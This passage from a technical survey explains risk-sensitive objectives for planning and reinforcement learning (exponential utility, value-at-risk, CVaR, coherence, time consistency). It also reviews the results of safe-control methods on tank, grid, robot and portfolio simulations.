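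Exponential utility also suits problems with many steps. If the next reward is $r$ and the rest of the run returns $R'$, then $e^{-\beta(r+R')} = e^{-\beta r}e^{-\beta R'}$, so rewards already received multiply every option by the same factor and cannot affect the choice. With a discount factor $\gamma$, however, $\rho_\beta(r + \gamma R') = r + \gamma\rho_{\beta\gamma}(R')$, so the risk parameter shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls from 1 to 0.35 in ten steps, and the best action then depends on the time as well as the state.

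David Jacobson applied the same criterion in 1973 to linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, a standard setting in control engineering. A one-step case shows what it does there. A controller in state $x$ applies a push $u$, and the next state is $x + u + w$, where the noise $w$ has variance σ². The cost is half the square of the push plus half the square of the next state. Minimising the average cost gives $u = -x/2$, whatever the noise. Minimising $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbf{E}[e^{\beta\,\text{cost}}]$ gives

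$$u = -\frac{x}{2 - \beta\sigma^2}.$$

The best push is still proportional to the state but grows with the noise. At βσ² = 0.5, the controller corrects two-thirds of the error instead of half. Once βσ² reaches 1, every push has infinite expected exponential cost, so the criterion can no longer rank them.

### Quantiles and tails

Value-at-risk is a quantile of the return, the level that the return fails to exceed with probability α:

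$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : \mathbf{P}(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The gambling plan returns 1 or less with probability exactly 0.10, so its value-at-risk at α = 0.1 is 1. The score would still be 1 if the worst outcome were −2,000. It also depends on a choice of convention, because any number from 1 to 2 is a valid 10% quantile of this plan. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use the highest valid quantile instead of the lowest, which gives both plans a score of 2.

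Apart from ties, requiring a value-at-risk of at least $b$ is the same as limiting the probability of a return below $b$ to α. Value-at-risk is therefore the closest of these rules to a risk limit, with "return below $b$" in place of an error state. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) instead fixes $b$ and maximises the probability of reaching it. It does this by including the return still needed in the state, so two drivers at the same junction may take different roads if one has ten minutes left and the other has thirty.

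CVaR averages over the tail instead of reading off its edge:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \operatorname{VaR}_u(R)\,du = \max_b\left(b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{E}\left[\max(b - R,\, 0)\right]\right).$$

The worst 10% of the gambling plan's outcomes consists of the 1% chance of −2 and the 9% chance of 1, and their average is (−0.02 + 0.09)/0.1 = 0.7. The second formula gives the same result, since at $b = 1$ the average shortfall below $b$ is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, and 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. This form is useful for computation because, for a given $b$, it contains only an ordinary expected value.

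### An adversary with a budget

There is another way to reach the figure of 0.7. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes before the plan runs, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. The planner then gets

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_q \sum_i q_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1,$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $x_i$. The adversary does most damage by raising the worst outcome to its cap, then the next worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes raised in this way had a true total probability of α, and each now counts 1/α times as much as before. Their new expected value is therefore the average of the worst share α. For the gambling plan the cap is a factor of ten. The probability of −2 rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the probability of 1 rises from 0.09 to 0.9,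 nothing remains for the outcome of 2, and the mean is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget". In a Markov decision process, the adversary can multiply transition probabilities by factors whose product along any one run is at most 1/α. This connects CVaR to robust planning, where the planner does not know the true transition probabilities and prepares for the worst ones in some plausible set. Because the planner prepares for the worst case, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats robust planning as a two-player game.

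Exponential utility also has an adversary, but this one faces a penalty instead of a cap. It can assign any probabilities $q$ to the possible outcomes. The penalty is $1/\beta$ times the relative entropy between $q$ and the true probabilities, which measures how far the two distributions differ. At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −2 in the gambling plan from 1% to 32%, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 permits at most 10%. An agent using exponential utility therefore rejects the plan, while one using CVaR accepts it.

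The equivalence makes human choices harder to interpret. A person who knows the true odds and evaluates a plan by CVaR behaves like a person who cares only about the average but overestimates the chance of a bad outcome. For a single plan, only a separate measurement of beliefs could tell them apart. Their choices could differ over many problems, because the probabilities that reproduce CVaR change with the plan, while the second person may hold the same beliefs throughout.

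### Learning from unequal prediction errors

Most of the rules so far need either the distribution of returns or a model that supplies it. Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier published a method in 2002 that needs neither. An ordinary learner changes its estimate of a state's value by a fraction η of the prediction error δ. Theirs first scales the error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\chi(\delta), \qquad \chi(\delta) = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0\end{cases}$$

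with $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ and κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.8 a disappointment moves the estimate nine times as far as a pleasant surprise of the same size. The estimate stops drifting where the scaled errors balance. If the gambling plan were a single gamble with value $v$, the balance would be

$$0.2 \times 0.9\,(2 - v) = 1.8 \times \left[0.09\,(v - 1) + 0.01\,(v + 2)\right],$$

which gives $v = 1.35$. The settling plan balances at 1.00. As κ approaches 1 the value approaches the worst case, and at κ = 0 it is the mean.

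The model that best fitted choices in Yael Niv's brain-scan experiment uses different learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. This method is a natural candidate for a biological mechanism because the learner stores only one number per state and doesn't need to represent probabilities. But the learner may look risk-averse without having any attitude to risk as such, since its caution comes entirely from how it updates that number.

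### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. Stated for returns, they are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that never does worse than another scores at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score.
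- Subadditivity: two ventures together score at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never counts against the planner. The name comes from stating the axiom for risk, where the combined figure is at most the sum.

| Rule | Monotone | Translation | Homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, worst case, CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unequal error scaling, one step, κ ≥ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
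| Value-at-risk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no |

Subtracting the variance can make a planner reject a free lottery ticket. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. With λ = 0.5 it scores −3.5, while having no ticket scores 0. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses a version that avoids this problem. It equals the mean minus half the variance as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1, but it doesn't penalize a plan for larger gains. Under this version, the ticket scores about 0.06.

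Value-at-risk can make two risks look worse together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose each of two independent pumps has a 4% chance of breaking and costing the owner 100. At α = 0.05, each pump alone has a value-at-risk of 0, because its chance of breaking is below 5%. The chance that at least one breaks is 7.84%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is −100. An inspector using this measure could approve each pump separately but reject the pair. CVaR gives −80 for each pump and about −103 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −160. Farhi mistakenly lists value-at-risk among the coherent measures.

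Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four as a requirement for reasonable people. A loss of 20,000 can ruin an owner for whom a loss of 10,000 is only painful, so doubling the stakes may more than double the risk. The property is easy to test for, though. If every payoff in the tree shrinks to a tenth, a chooser with exponential utility at β = 1 switches from settling to gambling, while a chooser who uses CVaR keeps the same plan whenever all payoffs are scaled by the same factor.

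### Probability weighting as a distortion

Two further requirements narrow the coherent measures. One is that the score should depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities. The other is that ventures which always rise and fall together should earn no credit for diversification. The measures that remain are distortion risk measures. To apply one, order the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, let $F_i$ be the probability of doing no better than $x_i$, and compute

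$$\rho_g(R) = \sum_i x_i\left[g(F_i) - g(F_{i-1})\right], \qquad F_0 = 0,\quad g(0) = 0,\quad g(1) = 1.$$

CVaR uses $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$. For the gambling plan, this turns the cumulative probabilities 0.01, 0.10 and 1 into 0.1, 1 and 1, which gives the adversary's weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.

Cumulative prospect theory also transforms cumulative probabilities, and Gagne and Dayan say that its weighting function can count as a distortion risk measure, but the resulting measure is not coherent. A distortion risk measure is coherent only if $g$ never gets steeper towards the good end, so that no outcome gets more weight per unit of probability than a worse one. Prospect theory breaks this condition because it gives extra weight to rare outcomes at both ends. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 1% chance of the worst loss gets a weight of about 4%, and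 a 1% chance of the best gain gets about 5.5%. The extra weight on gains can make a lottery ticket attractive, whereas a planner who uses CVaR never buys one that loses money on average, because CVaR is never above the mean. Prospect theory also includes a reference point and loss aversion, which distorting probabilities cannot produce.

### When a plan does not survive its own second stage

These scores all evaluate a whole plan from the start. Gagne and Dayan built their tree to show what can happen when the chooser evaluates the plan again partway through. At A, with α = 0.1, the gambling plan scores 0.7 and the settling plan scores 0, so the chooser goes right and intends to gamble at B. At B, the chooser applies CVaR at α = 0.1 again, but only to the outcomes still possible. The worst 10% of the gamble is now the outcome of −2, so gambling scores −2 and settling scores 0. The chooser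 therefore settles, following the plan that scored lower at A.

Gagne and Dayan call this fixed CVaR because the chooser uses the same α at every stage. It is not time-consistent, because the plan judged best at the start is no longer judged best at B. A risk limit that an operator reapplies after reading a storm forecast has the same problem.

Under precommitted CVaR, the risk level changes after each transition so that every later choice serves the original evaluation. The new level is the old one multiplied by the factor that the adversary applied to the transition's probability. From A, the adversary raises the probability of reaching B from 0.1 to 1, which uses up its whole budget, a factor of ten. It can't distort probabilities any further at B, so the chooser there should use α = 0.1 × 10 = 1, the plain average. The gamble is worth 0.7 on average and settling is worth 0, so the chooser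 gambles as planned.

This means that the chooser takes more risk after bad luck and less after good luck, which Gagne and Dayan compare to a form of the gambler's fallacy. It also means that an observer who sees only the choice at B cannot tell a precommitted CVaR chooser from a risk-neutral one. Like a risk limit applied once to a whole plan, the commitment is hard to defend to someone who has already reached B.

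Nested CVaR gives up the single evaluation from the start. It works backwards from the end and replaces each chance event by the CVaR of the values that follow it:

$$\rho = r_0 + \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\left(r_1 + \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\left(r_2 + \cdots\right)\right).$$

At B this gives settling 0 and gambling −2, so the chooser plans from the start to settle, and does so. The plan is consistent, but the caution compounds at each step, as Gagne and Dayan show by adding a remote danger to the tree. Both actions at B now carry a 10% chance of leading to state D, D leads to state E with probability 0.1, and E produces a loss of 5 with probability 0.1. The chance of losing 5 is 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from A. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR gives E a value of −5, because a loss with a 10% chance fills the whole tail. D then has a 10% chance of leading to a state worth −5, so D is also worth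 −5, and the same step repeats at B and at A. The chooser therefore goes left and accepts the certain loss of 4.

The plan of going right and settling at B has a mean of 1.7995 in this tree, and its CVaR as seen from A is −0.005. Under nesting, the agent rejects this plan because the adversary can multiply a probability by up to ten at each of four chance events, which is enough to raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1. The same α therefore implies very different degrees of risk aversion under the two schemes. For a tank controller that makes 24 hourly decisions, even a mild-looking α = 0.5 at each step lets the adversary multiply the probability of a run by up to $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million.

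Whether this is excessive depends on the use. Mortensen and Talebi note that a rule applied to the whole return may let a machine enter high-risk states if the whole run scores well, which might be unacceptable where safety is critical. All three forms reduce to the mean at α = 1 and approach the worst case as α approaches 0. Between these extremes, they can lead to different actions. The two-step task usually given to people is too simple to reveal these differences, but Gagne and Dayan propose a grid task that could.

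The other rules also differ in time consistency. Exponential utility without discounting leads to the same choice at both stages of the original tree. At β = 1 the gamble at B is worth −0.07, less than the 0 from settling, so the agent settles, as planned at A. Unequal error scaling behaves like a nested rule, because the learner updates each state from the value of the next one. At κ = 0.8 the gamble at B has a learned value of −0.5, so the learner settles, although applying the same scaling to whole plans gives a value of 1.35 for gambling and 1.00 for settling.

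### Which of these objectives a machine can solve

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary decision problem backwards from the end, using the best value of each later state to choose earlier actions. Nested rules fit this procedure directly, but precommitted CVaR does not, because the best action in a state depends on how much of the adversary's budget is left.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover it with a grid of values, and many later algorithms adopted the method. Hau and colleagues showed that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their example, a run begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives −50 with probability 0.4 or 100 with probability 0.6. The CVaR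 of the whole problem is 0 with the safe action and −14 with the risky one, so the best achievable value is 0, but the method returns 4.

The calculation gets the order of moves wrong. A real planner fixes a policy, and the adversary then responds to it. In the calculation, the adversary first divides the weight between the two states, and the planner chooses an action after seeing the division. If the adversary puts all the weight on state 1, the planner takes the risky action, which is worth 40 on average. If the adversary puts 40% there, the most damaging division against the risky action, the planner switches to the safe action and gets 6. The adversary's best choice is to put 60% on state 1, which makes either action worth 4. No actual policy achieves 4, because the planner must commit to a policy before the adversary divides the weight.

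The overestimate can also make the method choose the wrong action. In a second example, it expects a CVaR of 100 from an action whose true CVaR is 0, and passes over another action that is worth 50. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. They also show that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and that a similar one works for value-at-risk even when the program is choosing the policy. The value-at-risk version works because the division of the risk level is a maximisation too, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. Methods that add the accumulated reward to the state and use the formula with $b$ also remain correct, but the accumulated reward has no natural bounds, which makes the grid much larger. Gagne and Dayan used Chow's method to compute the precommitted policies for their grid task, so anyone who runs that task should recompute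 them.

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to a cause that limits more than one algorithm. They constructed a problem in which no single policy that chooses actions from the state and current risk level is best for every starting α, because different starting levels require conflicting actions. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution, rather than training one policy and adjusting its caution afterwards, as researchers had hoped to do.

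Uncertainty about the model restricts the choice of risk measure further. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study planners who do not know the transition probabilities and apply a risk measure to their uncertainty about the average return. The planners use ordinary dynamic programming, with no additions to the state. Among measures that are monotone and depend only on the distribution, this works only for the worst case, the best case and, if new transition probabilities are drawn at every step, the mean.

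Even the mean does not satisfy the usual recursion when the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the true average value is 2 ln 2, about 1.386, but putting that value into the recursion gives about 1.347. Each time the process continues, that is evidence that the unknown probability is high, but the state does not record it. The result does not apply to random outcomes under a known model, where undiscounted exponential utility has its own recursion. Benyamine and colleagues name two remedies, adding information to the state or using nested measures.

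Mortensen and Talebi count the simulator samples a program needs to come within a set distance of the best policy with high probability. For an ordinary average, the number grows as the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Under nested CVaR it also grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so moving from α = 0.5 to α = 0.05 multiplies the number by about 100. Under nested exponential utility with rewards between 0 and 1, it grows at least as fast as $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$ in the hardest problems, and Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm needs about the square of that factor. At β = 1 the factor is about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and nearly 500 million for γ = 0.95.

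No number of samples is enough to give such a guarantee for the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi's proof compares two machines. One always moves to a good state, and the other does so with probability $p$ just below 1 and otherwise moves to a bad state and stays there. Their worst-case values are far apart however close $p$ is to 1, but a program cannot tell the machines apart if its samples contain only good moves. If the bad move has a probability of one in a million, a program needs more than about 2.3 million samples to be wrong at most 5% of the time, and this number grows without limit as the bad move gets rarer. Heger's learner would eventually meet the bad move if it ran for ever, but no finite run could guarantee that it had already met the worst outcome.

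## Simulation: what the rules do to a controller

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their risk limit in two simulations, crossing a grid and controlling the chemical-plant tank. In both, a learning program started without a model of the process and had to estimate return and failure probability from experience.

### Raising the weight until the limit breaks

The program is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimated return for every combination of state and action and corrects it after each step. Geibel and Wysotzki's version keeps two estimates for taking action $u$ in state $x$: $Q(x,u)$ for the return and $\bar Q(x,u)$ for the failure probability. The action's score is $\xi Q(x,u) - \bar Q(x,u)$. The algorithm works as follows:

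1. Set ξ = 0, so that only the failure probability affects the score.
2. Take an action and observe the reward $r$, the failure cost $\bar r$ (1 if the run has ended in an error state, otherwise 0) and the next state $x'$. Find the action $u^*$ with the highest score in $x'$, and move both estimates a fraction η of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(x,u) + \eta\,\left(r + \gamma Q(x',u^*)\right)$$

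$$\bar Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar Q(x,u) + \eta\,\left(\bar r + \bar Q(x',u^*)\right)$$

3. Repeat step 2 until the policy is stable. At ξ = 0 this gives approximately the policy with the lowest failure probability. If even this policy breaks the limit, the problem has no solution.
4. Otherwise raise ξ slightly and learn again, starting from the estimates already reached.
5. Stop when the failure probability from some starting state exceeds the limit, and keep the best policy found that respects it.

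Both updates use the same next action $u^*$, so the two estimates describe a single policy. If each update used the action that was best for its own quantity, the estimates would combine the high return of a bold policy with the low failure probability of a cautious one.

For a fixed ξ and a finite number of states, the estimates converge if the return and the failure probability have the same discount factor. If only the return is discounted, the program may switch between policies forever. The search over ξ is not guaranteed to find the best policy under the limit, because some permitted policies do not score highest at any weight.

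### A grid with two dangerous edges

The first test used a 6×6 grid in which the 11 squares of the left column and bottom row are error states. One goal is at (2,2), next to both of these edges, and the other is at (6,6), in the far corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.79 and in one of the other three directions with probability 0.21. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes earlier arrival worth more. Geibel and Wysotzki limited the probability of failure to 0.13 from each of the 25 non-error squares.

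The minimum-risk policy met this limit everywhere and had a mean value of 0.442. The maximum-value policy had a mean value of 0.46 but broke the limit from two squares beside the edges, (5,2) and (2,5). The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that met the limit everywhere and resembled each of the other two in places.

Even the most cautious policy in this problem loses only 0.018 in value, or about 4%, because an agent that enters an error state can no longer reach a goal. Maximizing reward alone therefore already tends to keep the agent away from the edges. Maximizing reward and minimizing risk conflict mainly in squares such as (3,3), where the minimum-risk policy sends the agent to the distant goal to avoid the danger around the near one.

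Geibel and Wysotzki had no guarantee of convergence here, because they discounted the return but not the failure probability. The policy did settle as the learning rate η shrank, but that alone is weak evidence that the policy is good, since almost any learner settles as its learning rate approaches zero. It is more reassuring that they got the same policy when they discounted the failure probability during learning and used the undiscounted probability only to decide when to stop.

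### The feed tank

Controlling the tank involves a conflict between return and safety. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. At each step the controller picks one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05, and receives a penalty equal to the square of the outflow's distance from 0.8. The level then changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then recovers to 1.2.

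If the controller holds the outflow at 0.8, the average level reaches 0.74 after four steps, just below the ceiling of 0.75. With the random variation that Geibel and Wysotzki gave the inflow, the chance of being above the ceiling then is about 30%. After 14 steps the average level has fallen to 0.32, and the chance of being below the floor is about 13%. The lowest-cost policy therefore fails in at least four runs out of ten, and a safer one has to deviate from 0.8.

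Pu Li and three colleagues had treated this problem in 2002 as optimisation under a chance constraint. Their method assumes a linear system and normally distributed inflows, and produces a schedule of 16 outflows fixed in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained an open-loop learner, which also commits to a schedule, and a closed-loop learner, which reads the tank level before each choice. They trained each learner ten times and tested each policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared departure from 0.8 when the level must stay in range with a probability of 80% or 90%. Lower figures are better.

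| Controller | Reads the level | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li et al. | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Open-loop learner | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Closed-loop learner | yes | 0.00758 | 0.02 |

At 90% reliability, the closed-loop learner has less than half the cost of Li's schedule, but it also uses measurements of the tank level, which the schedule cannot. The open-loop learner gives a fairer comparison of the methods. Its cost is about 15% lower than the schedule's at 80% reliability and about 29% higher at 90%. Moving from 80% to 90% reliability multiplies the open-loop learner's cost by 6 but the closed-loop learner's by only 2.6, presumably because a controller that measures the level needs to correct the outflow only when the tank is close to its limits.

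In practice, the learned failure probabilities were noisy, so Geibel and Wysotzki chose the policy with the highest value among those whose estimated failure probability was low enough, rather than the one with the largest ξ that respected the limit. This favours policies whose failure probability the program has underestimated, so separate test runs are essential. Even 1,000 test runs leave a standard error of about one percentage point when the true failure rate is 10%.

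A harder version of the task also required the concentrations of two substances to stay in range. The learner's lowest failure probability was 0.062, so it could not have met a limit of 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that measurements of the inflow or of past levels would reduce this figure.

They also tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, which scales positive and negative prediction errors differently, with several values of the risk parameter κ. The learner settled on an outflow of 0.8 at every value. Under that policy, every reward and the value of every later state are 0, so there are no prediction errors to scale. Even an overflow causes no prediction error, since it ends the run and the simulation gives error states a value of 0. Because the reward doesn't include overflows, strongly risk-averse and strongly risk-seeking values of κ lead to the same dangerous policy.

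### Planning and learning with CVaR

Those experiments are two decades old, and more recent work often uses CVaR instead of a limit on failure. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that simulate thousands of possible futures before choosing an action. UCT, the standard planner of this kind, records only the average result of each action. The paper's two planners, CATSO and PATSO, record an approximate distribution of each action's results and choose by nested CVaR, with α between 0.05 and 0.25 depending on the problem. Trinh and colleagues ran each planner with 50 random seeds on five problems and tested its choices on 200 simulated runs per seed. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a catastrophe.

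| Problem | Catastrophe | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | losing the gamble | 59.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | worst cost on a risky road | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | falling off a cliff | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | bankruptcy | 10.6% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Guarded Maze | severe loss to a guard | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0 |

PATSO has fewer catastrophes than UCT on all five problems. CATSO is no better than UCT on the driving problem, perhaps because it sorts results into a limited number of evenly spaced values, which can blur the worst ones.

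In Risky Treasure, the safe option pays 2, while the gamble pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, an average of 194. UCT takes the gamble. The CVaR planners take the safe option, giving up 192 of average return to avoid a possible loss of 10. Any α below about 0.61 gives the same choice. At the value of 0.25 used here, the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes contains only losses, so the planners would take the safe option even if the prize were 500 million, which few people would call prudent.

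The choice of problems and baselines also favours the new planners. Trinh and colleagues chose problems where the best average and the best CVaR require different actions, and all their baselines maximise the average with no penalty for catastrophe. In Risky Treasure, an extra penalty of more than 320 for losing would make the safe option better on average than always gambling. The results show that planning for the average alone can be dangerous, but not whether CVaR works better than a well-chosen penalty or a limit.

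Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, measure lost return directly. Their learners maximise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, with CVaR evaluated over the whole run. In one set of experiments, the learners trained offline, using stored data without trying new actions. The tasks were allocating money among US shares, gold and cash, choosing drug doses for a simulated HIV patient, and controlling three simulated robots. The table compares an ordinary learner, TD3BC, with a version that maximises the weighted sum. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means an expert policy. CVaR here is the average of the worst 10% of runs for the HIV task and the worst 20% for the others.

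| Offline task | Mean, ordinary | Mean, mixed | CVaR, ordinary | CVaR, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, unseen years | 100.0 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 30.7 |
| HIV treatment | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Walker2D robot | 86.3 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 52.8 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Hopper robot | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 43.4 |

Only in the portfolio task did the learner give up some average return for better results in bad runs, as expected. In the HIV task both measures improved. The average could not have improved if the ordinary learner had already found the policy with the best average, so some of the gain must come from easier or more stable learning. On Hopper, the cautious objective did worse even on the measure it was meant to improve. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the worst outcomes were too noisy because they rest on few samples. The difference on Hopper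 is also uncertain, since the ordinary learner's mean score had a standard deviation of 16 across only five training runs.

Some learners combine extra weight on bad runs with an explicit constraint. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023), Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues trained simulated robots on six obstacle-filled navigation tasks. Their program limits the average cost of adverse events through a penalty weight that adapts during learning, as in the methods Szepesvári discusses. They found that giving bad runs moderately more weight produced more reward within that limit than treating all runs equally. However, limiting the average cost does not fix the probability of at least one accident.

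Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, separate the cost of safety violations from the cost of the task and penalize the CVaR of the safety cost. A designer can therefore be cautious about collisions without also being cautious about slow journeys, which a single CVaR of the whole return does not allow. In the paper's simulations, a wheeled robot reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than with risk-neutral methods.

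### Learning about failure without failing

A program that estimates failure probability from experience alone needs to observe failures. When failures are rare and runs are independent, an estimate based on $k$ failures has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. That requires about 1,000 runs if the failure probability is 0.1, and about ten million if it is one in 100,000. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the failure probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

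These figures assume a fixed policy, but a learner's policy keeps changing, so its past failures may be weak evidence of how dangerous it is now. The learner fails most at the start, when its estimates are poor. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm also has to exceed the limit to find it. This does no harm in a simulated tank, but in a real plant the last step of the search would run a policy known to be too dangerous.

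In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) observe that a program exploring at random must visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. They propose starting from an existing controller that is safe but not very good. Their program stores examples of what this controller does in different states, then adds small random changes to the actions and keeps those that improve the result. A state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored example. Whenever the program reaches an unknown state, the original controller takes over until the program returns to a known one.

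García and Fernández tested this on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business. The method treats unfamiliar states as likely to fail, because the program can detect unfamiliarity without having to fail first. However, an unfamiliar state may be harmless, and a state close to a safe example may still be dangerous. The method also depends on a controller that can recover from states outside its usual range. The designer chooses how much danger to accept by setting the size of the random changes. With no changes, the program would never crash, but it would never improve.

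Another remedy is to let failures happen in simulation, as Trinh and colleagues' planners do by simulating tens of thousands of possible futures. The designer can then make rare dangers more frequent than they are in reality. Suppose storms make up 1% of real days but 20% of simulated ones. Giving each stormy run a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 and each calm run a weight of 0.99/0.80 ≈ 1.24 restores the correct averages, and the learner still gets 20 times as many storms. *Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) notes that training on extra problem cases is common but can make performance worse in ordinary conditions. This is a danger when the designer leaves out the weights. Neither technique helps with a type of failure that the simulator does not include.

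### Learning from a few bad runs

CVaR makes the shortage of useful data worse. At α = 0.05, a learner that estimates CVaR from complete runs uses only the worst 50 of every 1,000. Moghimi and Ku describe a related problem that earlier researchers had named "blindness to success". Suppose 30 runs in 100 hit the guard in a maze and the other 70 go around him. At α = 0.2, the learner uses only the worst 20 runs, all of which hit the guard, so it learns nothing from the 70 that avoided him.

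The simplest remedy is to give the mean some weight, so that every run contributes to the objective. In Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment, the learner that maximised CVaR alone had a CVaR score of 22.7 over the training years, with a standard deviation of 48.0 between training runs. Putting 20% of the weight on the mean raised the score to 28.6 and cut the standard deviation to 24.4. In the unseen years, the mixed objective scored slightly lower than pure CVaR, 30.7 against 33.2, but its results again varied far less. Given this much variation, the experiment is stronger evidence that mixing makes learning steadier than that it finds safer policies.

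Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues weight bad runs more heavily without discarding the good ones. Their pessimistic version gives a run at the 5th percentile a weight of about 2.0, a median run 0.88 and a run at the 95th percentile 0.39. CVaR at α = 0.05 would instead give each of the worst 5% of runs a weight of 20 and the rest zero. This difference matters in small batches such as theirs, where they collected 30 runs before each update and the worst 5% would have been one and a half runs.

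Learners can also make more use of each run. Moghimi and Ku's program estimates the whole distribution of returns after each action, so successful runs still improve its predictions, although its lowest estimates are based on little data. Enwerem and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the sampled violation costs and calculate CVaR from it. The curve fills the gaps between observed costs, but it cannot reveal a disaster much worse than any in the sample.

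### Agents built to maximise prospect-theory value

Some designers have deliberately copied human attitudes to risk. Markowitz, Chau and Wang argued that people pay attention to rare but serious events and judge outcomes in context, and that ordinary learning programs do neither. They therefore trained a simulated robot to maximise the value that cumulative prospect theory assigns to a whole run.

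This value depends on how each run ranks among the others, so the usual step-by-step methods cannot compute it. The program collects a batch of runs, sorts them by total reward, converts the totals into gains or losses relative to a reference point, and weights them by rank.

The program first trains a neural network in the ordinary way to maximise expected reward. It then freezes every layer except the last, resets that layer and retrains it to maximise prospect-theory value. To find which way to adjust the last layer's weights, the program shifts them all by small random amounts, runs a batch of episodes, repeats this with the opposite shifts and compares the results. These comparisons are too noisy to train a large network from scratch, but they work for a single layer.

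Markowitz and colleagues compared agents trained on expected reward, CVaR and prospect-theory value. Each agent controlled a robot that had to cross a room full of simulated pedestrians who could not see it. The robot earned 0.1 for each unit of progress towards a goal 10 units away and lost 0.02 at every step. A run ended at the goal, at a collision or when time ran out, and a collision carried no penalty beyond the lost progress. A robot that arrived after 25 steps would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that crashed halfway after 12 steps would score 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. Compared with the agent trained on expected reward, a suitably configured prospect-theory agent had fewer bad outcomes and was only slightly slower in its best runs.

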